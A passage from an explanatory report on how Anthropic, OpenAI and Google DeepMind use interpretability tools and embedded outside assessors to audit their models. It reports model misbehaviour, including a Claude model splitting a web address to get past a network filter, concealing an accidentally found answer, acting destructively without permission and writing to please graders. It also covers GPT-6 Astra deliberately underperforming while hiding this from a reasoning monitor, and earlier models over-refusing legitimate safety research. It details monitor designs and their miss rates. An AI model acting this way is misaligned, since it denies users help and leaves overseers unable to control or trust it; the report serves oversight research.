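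Google DeepMind later used this audit as evidence that a simple contrast vector can do as well as a dictionary, which is fair for the steering. But the dictionary also ranked fake content at the top of a list without anyone having asked about it, which a contrast vector can't do. The team had already noticed the model's remarks about tests, so the discovery was partly prompted.

### Claude Opus 4.6: explaining odd behaviour

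In the February 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers mostly used interpretability to explain particular oddities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists dictionary features, attribution graphs and activation oracles as the three main tools. These oracles wrote 256 tokens about each activation, whereas those of Karvonen and colleagues answered questions.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One user wrote, in English, that their mother was asleep in the next room while they sat drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. The oracle described the text as Russian at the word "next", before the vodka is mentioned, and a feature for Russia became active at the same word. The researchers then ran the oracle on every token of five such conversations and searched its descriptions for the names of languages. In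 each conversation, the language of the eventual reply came up more than others, long before the reply began. So the model was replying in the language it had guessed was the user's native one.

In the second case, a tool gave Claude the answer 492 to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and Claude reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, which raised the possibility that Claude was lying on purpose. An attribution graph suggested instead that Claude had worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. Its own calculation and the tool's output then both influenced the number it reported, and its own calculation had the stronger influence.

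That explains where the number came from, but not whether Claude registered the mismatch afterwards. After Claude wrote "491", deception features were active and the oracle described a response that was subtly wrong or deceptive. The researchers also had the model continue the conversation as the user, and it wrote things like "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" This last check needs no access to activations, and its agreement with the oracle makes the oracle's description easier to believe.

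Anthropic also used attribution graphs to explain "answer thrashing", in which the model repeatedly worked out one answer but wrote another. In one geometry problem the correct answer was 24, but a faulty label had rewarded 48 during training. The graph traced the wrong answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. The model had memorised 48 but could also detect that it was wrong. A feature for panic and anxiety was active in such episodes. It was active in about 0.5% of all reinforcement learning episodes, including many that showed no distress in the text.

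Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment with four contrast vectors. Two of them used prompts published in a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues, but neither had much effect. The effective vector contrasted an assistant undergoing testing with one having a conversation. Suppressing it made the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts, though the model still behaved better than Sonnet 4.5 did without steering. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes stayed near zero. Scores on two biology tasks didn't change, so there was no sign that the model had been withholding knowledge.

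The researchers also used the oracle to estimate how often the model suspected a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each blackmail run and counted the run as aware if the oracle's description of at least one token suggested that the model suspected a test. By this measure, unspoken awareness was very common, and steering reduced but did not eliminate it. The drop is informative, but the absolute level isn't, because false positives accumulate across the 50 tokens. If an oracle wrongly mentioned a test on just 2% of tokens, it would flag $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%, of runs in which the model suspected nothing.

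### Claude Mythos Preview: watching the training

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger operation. The team chose dictionary features for worrying concepts such as deception and cheating, and regularly checked them on samples from the model's training. They flagged transcripts in which a feature was more active than in 99% of comparison transcripts. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups with a mundane explanation, and people read the worst of the rest.

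A feature for guilt flagged an episode in which Claude had to delete some files. Because of a bug, it had no tool for deleting, so it emptied them instead. The result was acceptable, and a reader of the transcript might have overlooked the episode, but rewarding such behavior could teach the model to override limits that it represents as real.

The team also studied why early versions sometimes took destructive actions without permission, such as overwriting a colleague's work. They cut off real transcripts just before the destructive action, steered the model and let it continue. Emotion vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model pause to think less often and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did persona vectors for traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". In Sonnet 4.5, steering towards calm had stopped blackmail.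 Steering towards calm is therefore not always safer, since it seems to reduce harm from desperation but increase harm from haste.

Reading a feature as a measure of bad intent can also mislead. In one episode, Claude searched a running program's memory for login credentials it lacked, and a feature for unsafe and risky code was active throughout much of the search. Weakening that feature made Claude do the job by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the search, because Claude called the task unsafe and refused. The feature seems to represent both the dangerous act and the judgment that it is bad.

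In two rarer cases, both from early versions, Claude concealed what it had done. In one, it had been told not to look at certain records, but it accidentally found the answer through a search that was too broad, and submitted it. It then widened its stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. No worrying features were active when Claude wrote the search, which supports the view that finding the answer was an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer was on the screen, and features for avoiding suspicion became active when Claude chose the margin. Claude had already revealed its plan for the margin in its written reasoning, so the features were mostly useful for showing when the accident turned into concealment.

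Anthropic measured evaluation awareness with its verbalizer, which it had introduced in February under the name "activation oracle". The researchers left out scenarios that openly mention testing and read the activation at the start of each of Claude's turns. Of these turns, 83.0% had no sign of awareness, spoken or not, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% had clear signs, mostly unspoken. Of whole conversations, 71.3% had no unspoken awareness. In about 2,700 turns of real programming work by Anthropic staff, the verbalizer found it in seven, or 0.3%.

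The comparison with real work shows that the verbalizer doesn't report a test in every situation. But the staff were doing ordinary programming, while the audit included a scenario with a dark-web shop selling enriched uranium. A verbalizer that associates strange situations with tests would produce the same difference. A separate probe for awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

Suppressing awareness again moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly help with misuse. This time the steered model still behaved better than Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

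### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: the model and its graders

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is available to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, the company ran probes on every transcript, rather than a sample, for most of post-training. A Claude-based investigator then used the natural language autoencoder (NLA), the finished version of the verbalizer, to look for places in the suspicious transcripts where the model's internals didn't match the text.

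Some of what the NLA found was also visible in Claude's output. In one test, Claude had no permission to use the internet, and a filter blocked its first attempt. Claude wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable, and it then split the web address into pieces so that the filter wouldn't recognise it. The NLA described a trick to get past the filter, but a careful reader would have seen that from the command. In another case, Claude described an image in detail although there was no image. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned fabrication, which Claude's output alone didn't show and which suggests that Claude wasn't simply mistaken.

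The NLA was most useful when Claude's text gave no reason for its behavior. In one case, Claude was asked to search a collection exhaustively but stopped after one search. The NLA's descriptions mentioned running out of tokens, although Claude had 2.43 million left. If that is why it stopped, the problem needs a different fix than laziness would. Nobody tested this explanation, and Anthropic warns that the NLA can invent things. Cases where the text gives no reason will matter more as models write out less of their reasoning.

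The most thorough investigation concerned grader awareness, a model's recognition during training that something will score its work. The team studied a somewhat different version of Mythos 5 on programming tasks. They sampled 50 tokens per transcript and had Claude judge whether the NLA's descriptions only noted that a grader existed or showed the model trying to please it. Both kinds of description became more common during training, and both were more common on tasks whose graders Anthropic had judged easier to exploit. Descriptions of the model trying to please the grader appeared almost only on those tasks. The team could not find the concept with sparse autoencoders, but probes made from contrasting prompts gave results consistent with the NLA's.

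Steering against grader awareness made Claude less likely to flag small decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, and announce that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell, so the graders had apparently been rewarding these habits. The steering mostly changed how Claude presented its work and had little effect on the code. When the team rewrote the training prompts to look like real use, the habits also declined, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Grader awareness is therefore one of several causes of the habits.

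Evaluation awareness was harder to measure than before. The team used the NLA, probes, and the model's own estimate, given afterwards, of how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three measures distinguished tests from real work and rose as scenarios became more suspicious, but they agreed only slightly on individual conversations. Anthropic has also counted the NLA's or oracle's descriptions differently in each system card, so the figures can't show whether unspoken awareness is rising.

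The suppression experiment gave its least clear result here. The team used a tenth of the earlier steering strength and 200 scenarios in which the model often mentioned tests. Of three vectors, only the one made from prompts about behaving differently when unobserved clearly reduced talk of tests and increased misbehaviour. Control vectors with irrelevant content, such as a train arriving or leaving, sometimes increased misbehaviour by a comparable amount. In Sonnet 4.5, random directions had produced no such increase on the honeypots.

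### Where the methods came from

The table lists the closest outside predecessor of each tool and the grade of influence. "Immediate author" means whoever made the version Anthropic used.

| Finding | Tool | Immediate author | Nearest outside ancestor | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5: features for fake content grew during training | Sparse autoencoder | Anthropic staff | Conjecture's autoencoder of 2022 | Parallel work |
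| Sonnet 4.5: an exaggerated model mentions tests sooner | Logit diff amplification | Anthropic staff | Goodfire's method | Credited descent |
| All four audits: suppressing awareness can increase misbehaviour | Contrast vectors | Anthropic staff | Activation addition, by Turner and colleagues | Credited descent, through later papers |
| Opus 4.6: sources of the answers 491 and 48 | Attribution graphs | Anthropic staff | Transcoder circuits, by Dunefsky and colleagues | Credited descent |
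| Opus 4.6: the model guessed the user's native language | Activation oracle | Anthropic staff, after a fellowship project | LatentQA, from UC Berkeley | Credited descent |
| Mythos Preview: calm increases destructive actions | Emotion vectors | Anthropic staff | Turner and colleagues; Zou and colleagues | Credited descent |
| Mythos Preview: clear signs of awareness in 7.6% of turns | Verbalizer | Anthropic fellows and staff | LatentQA, SelfIE and Patchscopes | Credited descent |
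| Mythos 5: unspoken reasoning about graders | Natural language autoencoder | Anthropic fellows and staff | Redwood's proposal of 2023; Chalnev's version of 2026 | Credited descent for the verbalizer, parallel work for the autoencoder |
| Mythos 5: suspicious training transcripts | Linear probes | Anthropic staff | Probes from universities, such as Li and colleagues' | No documented link |

Two of these grades are debatable. Anthropic does not name a source for the contrast vectors in its audits, and the credit comes from its 2026 paper on emotions. The attribution graphs for Opus 4.6 are further from the outside work than the 2025 graphs because they used crosscoders, which Anthropic designed, instead of transcoders.

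Fellowships also make it hard to say whether the oracles are an outside method. Anthropic calls the paper by Karvonen and colleagues "our work", although most of its authors were not at the company.

Most of the findings rest on methods that came at least partly from outside work, but Anthropic largely developed the ways of applying them itself. Comparing snapshots, checking every training transcript and studying how a model responds to its graders all require material that Anthropic doesn't share. An outside group could have invented any of the tools in the table using an open model, but it would have needed that material to find that Mythos 5 was writing for its graders.

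### Did the findings change training or release?

For both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, Anthropic says that it sometimes changed training to fix problems that the monitoring had revealed, but it doesn't specify which. It never used the features or probes as a direct reward signal. This makes sense because a model that loses reward whenever a deception probe is active may learn to deceive in a way the probe misses. Anthropic made no changes to training in direct response to grader awareness.

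None of the four cards attributes a release decision to an interpretability finding. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, and judged that none of the problems it found in Opus 4.6 was serious enough to affect release. Its main practical lesson from the Sonnet 4.5 audit was that tests needed to be more realistic.

A better-documented change to training came from outsiders who looked only at behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute told Anthropic that Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused some of its requests for help with safety research. Anthropic reproduced the problem, worked on it for Opus 4.6, and cut refusals in its own test from around 60% to 14%. Interpretability was used afterwards to explain a refusal that remained. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were already active while the model read a legitimate request to disguise safety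 tests. This supports the reading that the model mistook the request for a harmful one and wasn't making up an excuse.

### What independent checks exist

Outside groups have tested the models' behaviour, but the cards report no outside rerun of the internal analyses. The institute had three working days with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received one version on 24 January and a second on 26 January, and found that the model often said it was being tested. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because useful experiments would have taken much longer. Anthropic had the same problem but could at least steer the model against this awareness, which requires access to its activations.

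Behavioural tests can still corroborate an internal finding. In the institute's tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.4% for Sonnet 4.5. But when the testers showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5. These results match what the activation oracle had suggested, that the model can recognise an evaluation but seldom says so, and the institute obtained them without an oracle.

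Outsiders have also found a fault in one of the methods. In work that Goodfire published, Aranguri and Bloom argued that the vector contrasting testing with conversation may also make a model friendlier and more conversational. Anthropic says its own experiments support this. The two prompts used to create the vector were public, so anyone with an open model could examine the same contrast.

The criticism matters most for Opus 4.6, because this was the only vector that had much effect on that model. A friendlier assistant might well cooperate more with a user who wants to do harm, whether or not it suspects a test. The honeypot results for Sonnet 4.5 are less vulnerable to this criticism, since several unrelated directions produced misaligned actions there. Settling the question for Opus 4.6 would require repeating the experiment with a vector that changes only friendliness, and only people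 with access to the model's weights can do that. The six METR employees who have worked with Anthropic's internal tools since October 2026 might be able to, if those tools include steering tools.

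## How do OpenAI and Google DeepMind use internal methods on their own models?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, read their own models' activations. Both do this with probes while the public is using the models, mainly to catch users who want help with an attack. OpenAI has also used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to explain why bad training in one narrow area can make a model malicious in general.

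### The linear probe

The simplest probe, a linear classifier, comes from academic research. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what each layer of a network contributes. They found that the deeper the layer, the more easily the probe could separate the categories the network was learning. Using probes as safety monitors came later.

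If a prompt has $n$ tokens and $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$, a linear probe computes

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

It learns the direction $w$ and the number $b$ from labelled examples, and $p$ is its estimate of the probability that the prompt is harmful. If $w = (2, -1)$, $b = -0.5$ and two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (2, 1), the tokens score 2 and 3, so $s$ is 2 and $p$ is 0.88.

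The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. If each activation vector has 5,000 numbers, the probe adds 5,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 10 billion weights does roughly 10 billion.

### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes DeepMind's attempt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on requests placed inside whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. An ordinary linear probe missed 14% of the requests in short prompts and 99% of those in long ones.

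The likely cause is averaging scores across tokens. Suppose harmless tokens score −1 and an attack contains 20 tokens that score 10. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.2, which looks harmful. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, it is −0.98, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

Using the highest token score instead solves this, but gives a long prompt more chances to produce a high score by accident. If one harmless token in 100,000 sets off the probe, a prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain nine of them on average. One DeepMind probe that used the highest score flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

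The design the team selected is a compromise. It averages the scores within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average:

$$f = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is a token's score and $\alpha_j$ is its learned weight. An attack no longer has to outweigh the rest of the prompt to be detected, and a single stray token is less likely to cause a false alarm.

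| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Attacks disguised in a story missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe (learned weights, no windows) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| The same, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
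| Windowed attention probe (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The probe's overall error of 2.64% counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so the probe can miss more than 2.64% of attacks. It missed 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked into a story. The paper says at one point that a probe outperformed all the language models, but in its results Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both had a lower overall error than any probe.

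The probe's main advantage is its cost, which was more than 10,000 times lower than a language-model monitor's. When the two are combined, the probe decides alone if its score is very low or very high, and passes uncertain prompts to Flash. Passing on 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either had alone, and a version that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash still beat Flash. However, the error bars are wide and many overlap.

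Training on long prompts worked about as well as the new design, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by trial and error, to generate about 2,500 probe designs. Some were based on maximum scores, though the team had not described that approach to the system, and the final design had an overall error of 2.53%.

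DeepMind says this work informed the misuse probes now running in public versions of Gemini. However, the published error rates come from offline tests. They concern what users ask for, so they are not evidence about whether Gemini itself has bad intentions.

Kramár and colleagues credit the windows to a 2025 paper by McKenzie and colleagues, and the attention probe to the paper in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found little use for SAE probes. Engels had since moved from MIT to DeepMind. Bilal Chughtai, another author of the Gemini paper, had co-written a study on detecting deception with linear probes, which Shallow Review's *Monitoring concepts* lists among the main results in this area. The right grade is credited descent because Kramár and colleagues specify which part came from whom. DeepMind's contribution was to combine the parts and test on traffic that outsiders don't have.

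### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic reached the same method while trying to make an existing safeguard cheaper. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate language models that screen conversations with Claude. They blocked many jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. Later in 2025, Hoagy Cunningham and others at Anthropic showed that a classifier could reuse the activations Claude had already computed.

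The moving-average probe in the table is DeepMind's version of one from that Anthropic work, trained on DeepMind's own data. It caught nearly all the long attacks, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Because DeepMind tested its own version, the result doesn't show how well Anthropic's probes work on Claude.

For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic trained a linear probe on the activations of all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers at once, whereas DeepMind had used a single middle layer. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the probe was almost as hard to fool as separate classifiers made from whole language models.

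The probe and a separate classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so pairing them is more useful than pairing two separate classifiers. If each misses 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when their mistakes are independent, compared with 10% when they miss the same attacks.

### OpenAI's persona features

In early 2025 Betley and colleagues, who worked outside the labs, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that the model also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tried to explain it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

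They first showed that code was not essential, since bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect. When a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

To find the cause, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, then narrowed the features down in steps:

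1. They ran the model before and after the bad training on 44 test questions, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.
2. They steered the original model with each of these, to see which made it misaligned.
3. They kept the ten with the strongest effect, after limiting the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

Wang and colleagues call the feature that controlled misalignment most strongly the "toxic persona" feature. It is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and steering away from it suppressed the malice in the retrained models. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, some of them nasty. Activating such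 a character is an easy way to produce bad advice about cars, but the same character also gives harmful advice on other subjects, such as robbing banks.

For an auditor, the most useful result is that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Answers became misaligned only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The misalignment was also easy to undo, since 120 examples of secure code reduced a misaligned model's score to 0.1%.

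Wang and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that SAEs got them further, and faster, than simpler methods, which made them more optimistic about the technique. DeepMind had published its negative results three months earlier. The two are compatible, because DeepMind had concluded that SAEs are good for discovery, and the OpenAI team had not known in advance to look for characters. But an SAE may not have been necessary. At about the same time, Soligo and colleagues, including Nanda and Rajamanoharan of DeepMind, found that separately trained misaligned models share nearly the same direction in their activations.

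OpenAI also knew what misbehaviour to look for, because Betley's group had already found it and written questions that reveal it. When Wang and colleagues ranked features without those questions, using only the bad training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. They did not try to identify which features mattered without using the questions. They also acknowledge that the flaw was easy to spot and the retraining short, so a real audit would be harder.

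OpenAI picked out the features by examining models that were already misaligned, so the features might only describe the change and not cause it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona directions before training any misaligned model and comparing them with random directions.

OpenAI directly used the 44 questions from Betley's group. It also reused the group's coding prompts, which the group had adapted from an Anthropic dataset, so this material passed from one lab to another through outside researchers. The steering method builds on work by Turner's group and Anthropic, both of which the paper cites. For the dictionary, it cites Cunningham's 2023 paper from outside the labs, Anthropic's work and OpenAI's own TopK paper.

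### Activation classifiers in OpenAI's system cards

That study was an experiment on deliberately damaged models. When examining models before release, OpenAI has relied much more on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025) points to a section of the GPT-5 system card on monitoring this reasoning in real use, and says no frontier developer had explicitly reported doing so before.

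OpenAI began using model activations in its safeguards in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces "activation classifiers" for Sol and Terra, the two larger models of that family. If the activations suggest that the model is about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a second check examines the content, then either resumes the answer or stops it for good. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company kept this system and also uses activation classifiers to decide which conversations a slower reasoning model should examine. OpenAI trains the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ.

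These classifiers target biological, chemical and cyber misuse. DeepMind's probes similarly target cyberattacks. The cards don't give the classifiers' formula, error rates or an outside source for their design, so the grade is "no documented link".

OpenAI tests whether Astra is misaligned mainly by reading its chain of thought and watching its actions. In one test, it replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had a monitor read the results. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, up from 2.8% for Sol. This figure excludes any suspicion that Astra did not write down. Anthropic tries to measure such unwritten suspicion with its verbalizer.

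The method is also becoming less reliable. OpenAI tested how well its models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve ones that take a person about 3.6 minutes.

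Monitoring a model's actions can make up for some of this. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server and hide its reasoning, a monitor that saw everything caught every successful attack. Deliberate underperformance is much harder to catch, because an intentionally wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told it to do badly. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra got wrong on purpose. The monitor caught nearly all of Sol's.

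The Astra card lists activation monitoring among the alternatives that OpenAI is investigating, but SecurityWeek reported the month before that OpenAI was already using activation classifiers. They inspect a model's internal activity at every token, as part of new controls on OpenAI's research systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that OpenAI stops a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The classifiers may be able to detect dangerous activity, such as hacking, but not deception. OpenAI has not explained why the accounts differ.

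A probe for deception is harder to build than one for misuse. A company can collect thousands of requests for help with a cyberattack and label them confidently, but it rarely knows for certain that a model was being deceptive. Outsiders have worked on this problem for some time. Shallow Review lists Apollo Research's deception probes and an AI Security Institute investigation into using internals to detect deliberate underperformance. OpenAI could try both approaches on Astra's spoiled answers, which it knows were deliberate because it gave the instructions.

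## What do startups and nonprofits supply to the labs?

Outside groups supply frontier labs with software and hosting, research methods, independent assessments, and work on the labs' own models. People who have used only open models can supply software and methods. But an assessor or contractor has to work inside the company, mostly on the company's terms, which makes it harder to stay independent.

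### Software and hosting

Decode Research is the main supplier of hosting. Its website, Neuronpedia, hosts demos of tools from two competing labs, including Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and Anthropic's attribution graphs. The labs release files and code, which Decode turns into browser tools. An August 2025 update let users steer features directly in a graph. When Lin turned down the "capital" features on the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Texas" instead of "Austin". The same update added graphs for Qwen3 4B, an open model that writes out its reasoning, using transcoders from Anthropic's fellows. Prompts were limited to 64 tokens, far too short for most transcripts an auditor would want to examine.

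In return, the labs get users for their releases. They may also get recruits, since the same newsletter advertised a fellowship under DeepMind's Neel Nanda. Neither lab needs Neuronpedia to study its own closed models, and either could build a similar website. Decode therefore probably affects audits indirectly, through the people who learn the methods there.

EleutherAI's library for training cross-layer transcoders mainly helps universities and other small groups, because frontier labs have plenty of GPUs.

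### Methods the labs took up

One of EleutherAI's ideas, the skip transcoder, has been more useful to a lab than its software, since DeepMind appears to have adopted it.

Apollo Research's clearest contribution to a lab is end-to-end training of sparse autoencoders, which DeepMind used for part of Gemma Scope 2 and credited by name. The paper on this method was one of three that Apollo's interpretability team published in its first year (Apollo Research, 2024). At that time, the team was also starting to explore white-box tests for deception.

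The evidence for Transluce is weaker. Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders cites Transluce's 2025 decoder, but only as one of several earlier methods.

The startup Goodfire has the most direct link to an audit, because Anthropic used Goodfire's logit diff amplification on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method is a short formula, so Anthropic could apply it without Goodfire's software or staff. A startup can't charge for a published formula, which is presumably one reason Goodfire also offers a platform for analysing models' internals.

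### Goodfire and the two labs

Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, and OpenAI recently considered buying it. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata wrote the October essay against superposition.

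Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). "Valuable" could mean more useful to the world or worth more money. Either way, a sale would probably have stopped Goodfire from supplying OpenAI's competitors.

Money reaches interpretability work outside the labs unevenly. In one case the price was more than $5 billion, while the maintainer of TransformerLens had to ask for crowdfunding.

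### How embedded assessments came about

Outside testers used to get a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough:

- A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor.
- The risk depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.
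- A model may recognise that it is being tested.

Apollo's main example is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final model could not have caught it.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to host independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees. On 12 September Altman made a similar promise of "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Later that month OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it.

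Researchers were also proposing standards. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear way to escalate disputes. It also recommended that assessors cover at least three areas: how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

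### What the four assessors may inspect

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a first phase with four organisations. Depending on the task, an assessor may get access to model checkpoints (snapshots from training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to staff.

| Assessor | Task | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records from monitoring |
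| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | The models' internals |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints and transcripts from that run, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |

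Only Goodfire has the specific task of analysing model internals. The other three mainly study behaviour, written reasoning and company records, although two of them, Apollo and Transluce, have experience reading activations.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert OpenAI's control, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. Examining model internals could be especially useful for the last claim, because GPT-6 Astra can hide deliberate errors from a monitor that reads its written reasoning, but the plan might still be detectable in its activations.

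Apollo Research and OpenAI had worked together before. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions their joint studies of training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. One study found that, as reinforcement learning continued, models could increasingly favour what a grader wanted over what the user had asked for. Anthropic found a related problem in Claude Mythos 5. Apollo also tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage as part of OpenAI's July 2026 system card.

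METR sets its own priorities within the training run it is studying. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again, after a recent stress test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a lighter form of access that the organization tried earlier in the year. Each participating company shared its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after the companies approved which of their secrets it could disclose.

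### Disputes and conflicts of interest

Transluce has published detailed terms for its work with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff work at OpenAI's offices for six weeks from early December, on devices OpenAI provides. They can use some of their own tools and ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

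If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI, and can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, it can go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the full, unredacted report. Transluce can therefore bypass the staff whose work it is judging, although the committee is still part of the foundation behind OpenAI.

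OpenAI's protocols for the assessments also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which in auditing usually limit how soon someone can move between the auditor and the company. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This screening is reasonable for people who will handle trade secrets, but it also gives OpenAI some control over who examines it.

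Goodfire is an obvious case for conflict disclosure because one of OpenAI's main competitors has invested in it and OpenAI recently tried to buy it.

### What the assessors can publish

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models.

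Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training encourages and another on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

Under a further rule, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo could check the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI against rumours, but Apollo may need access to the logs to publish a claim that OpenAI won't confirm.

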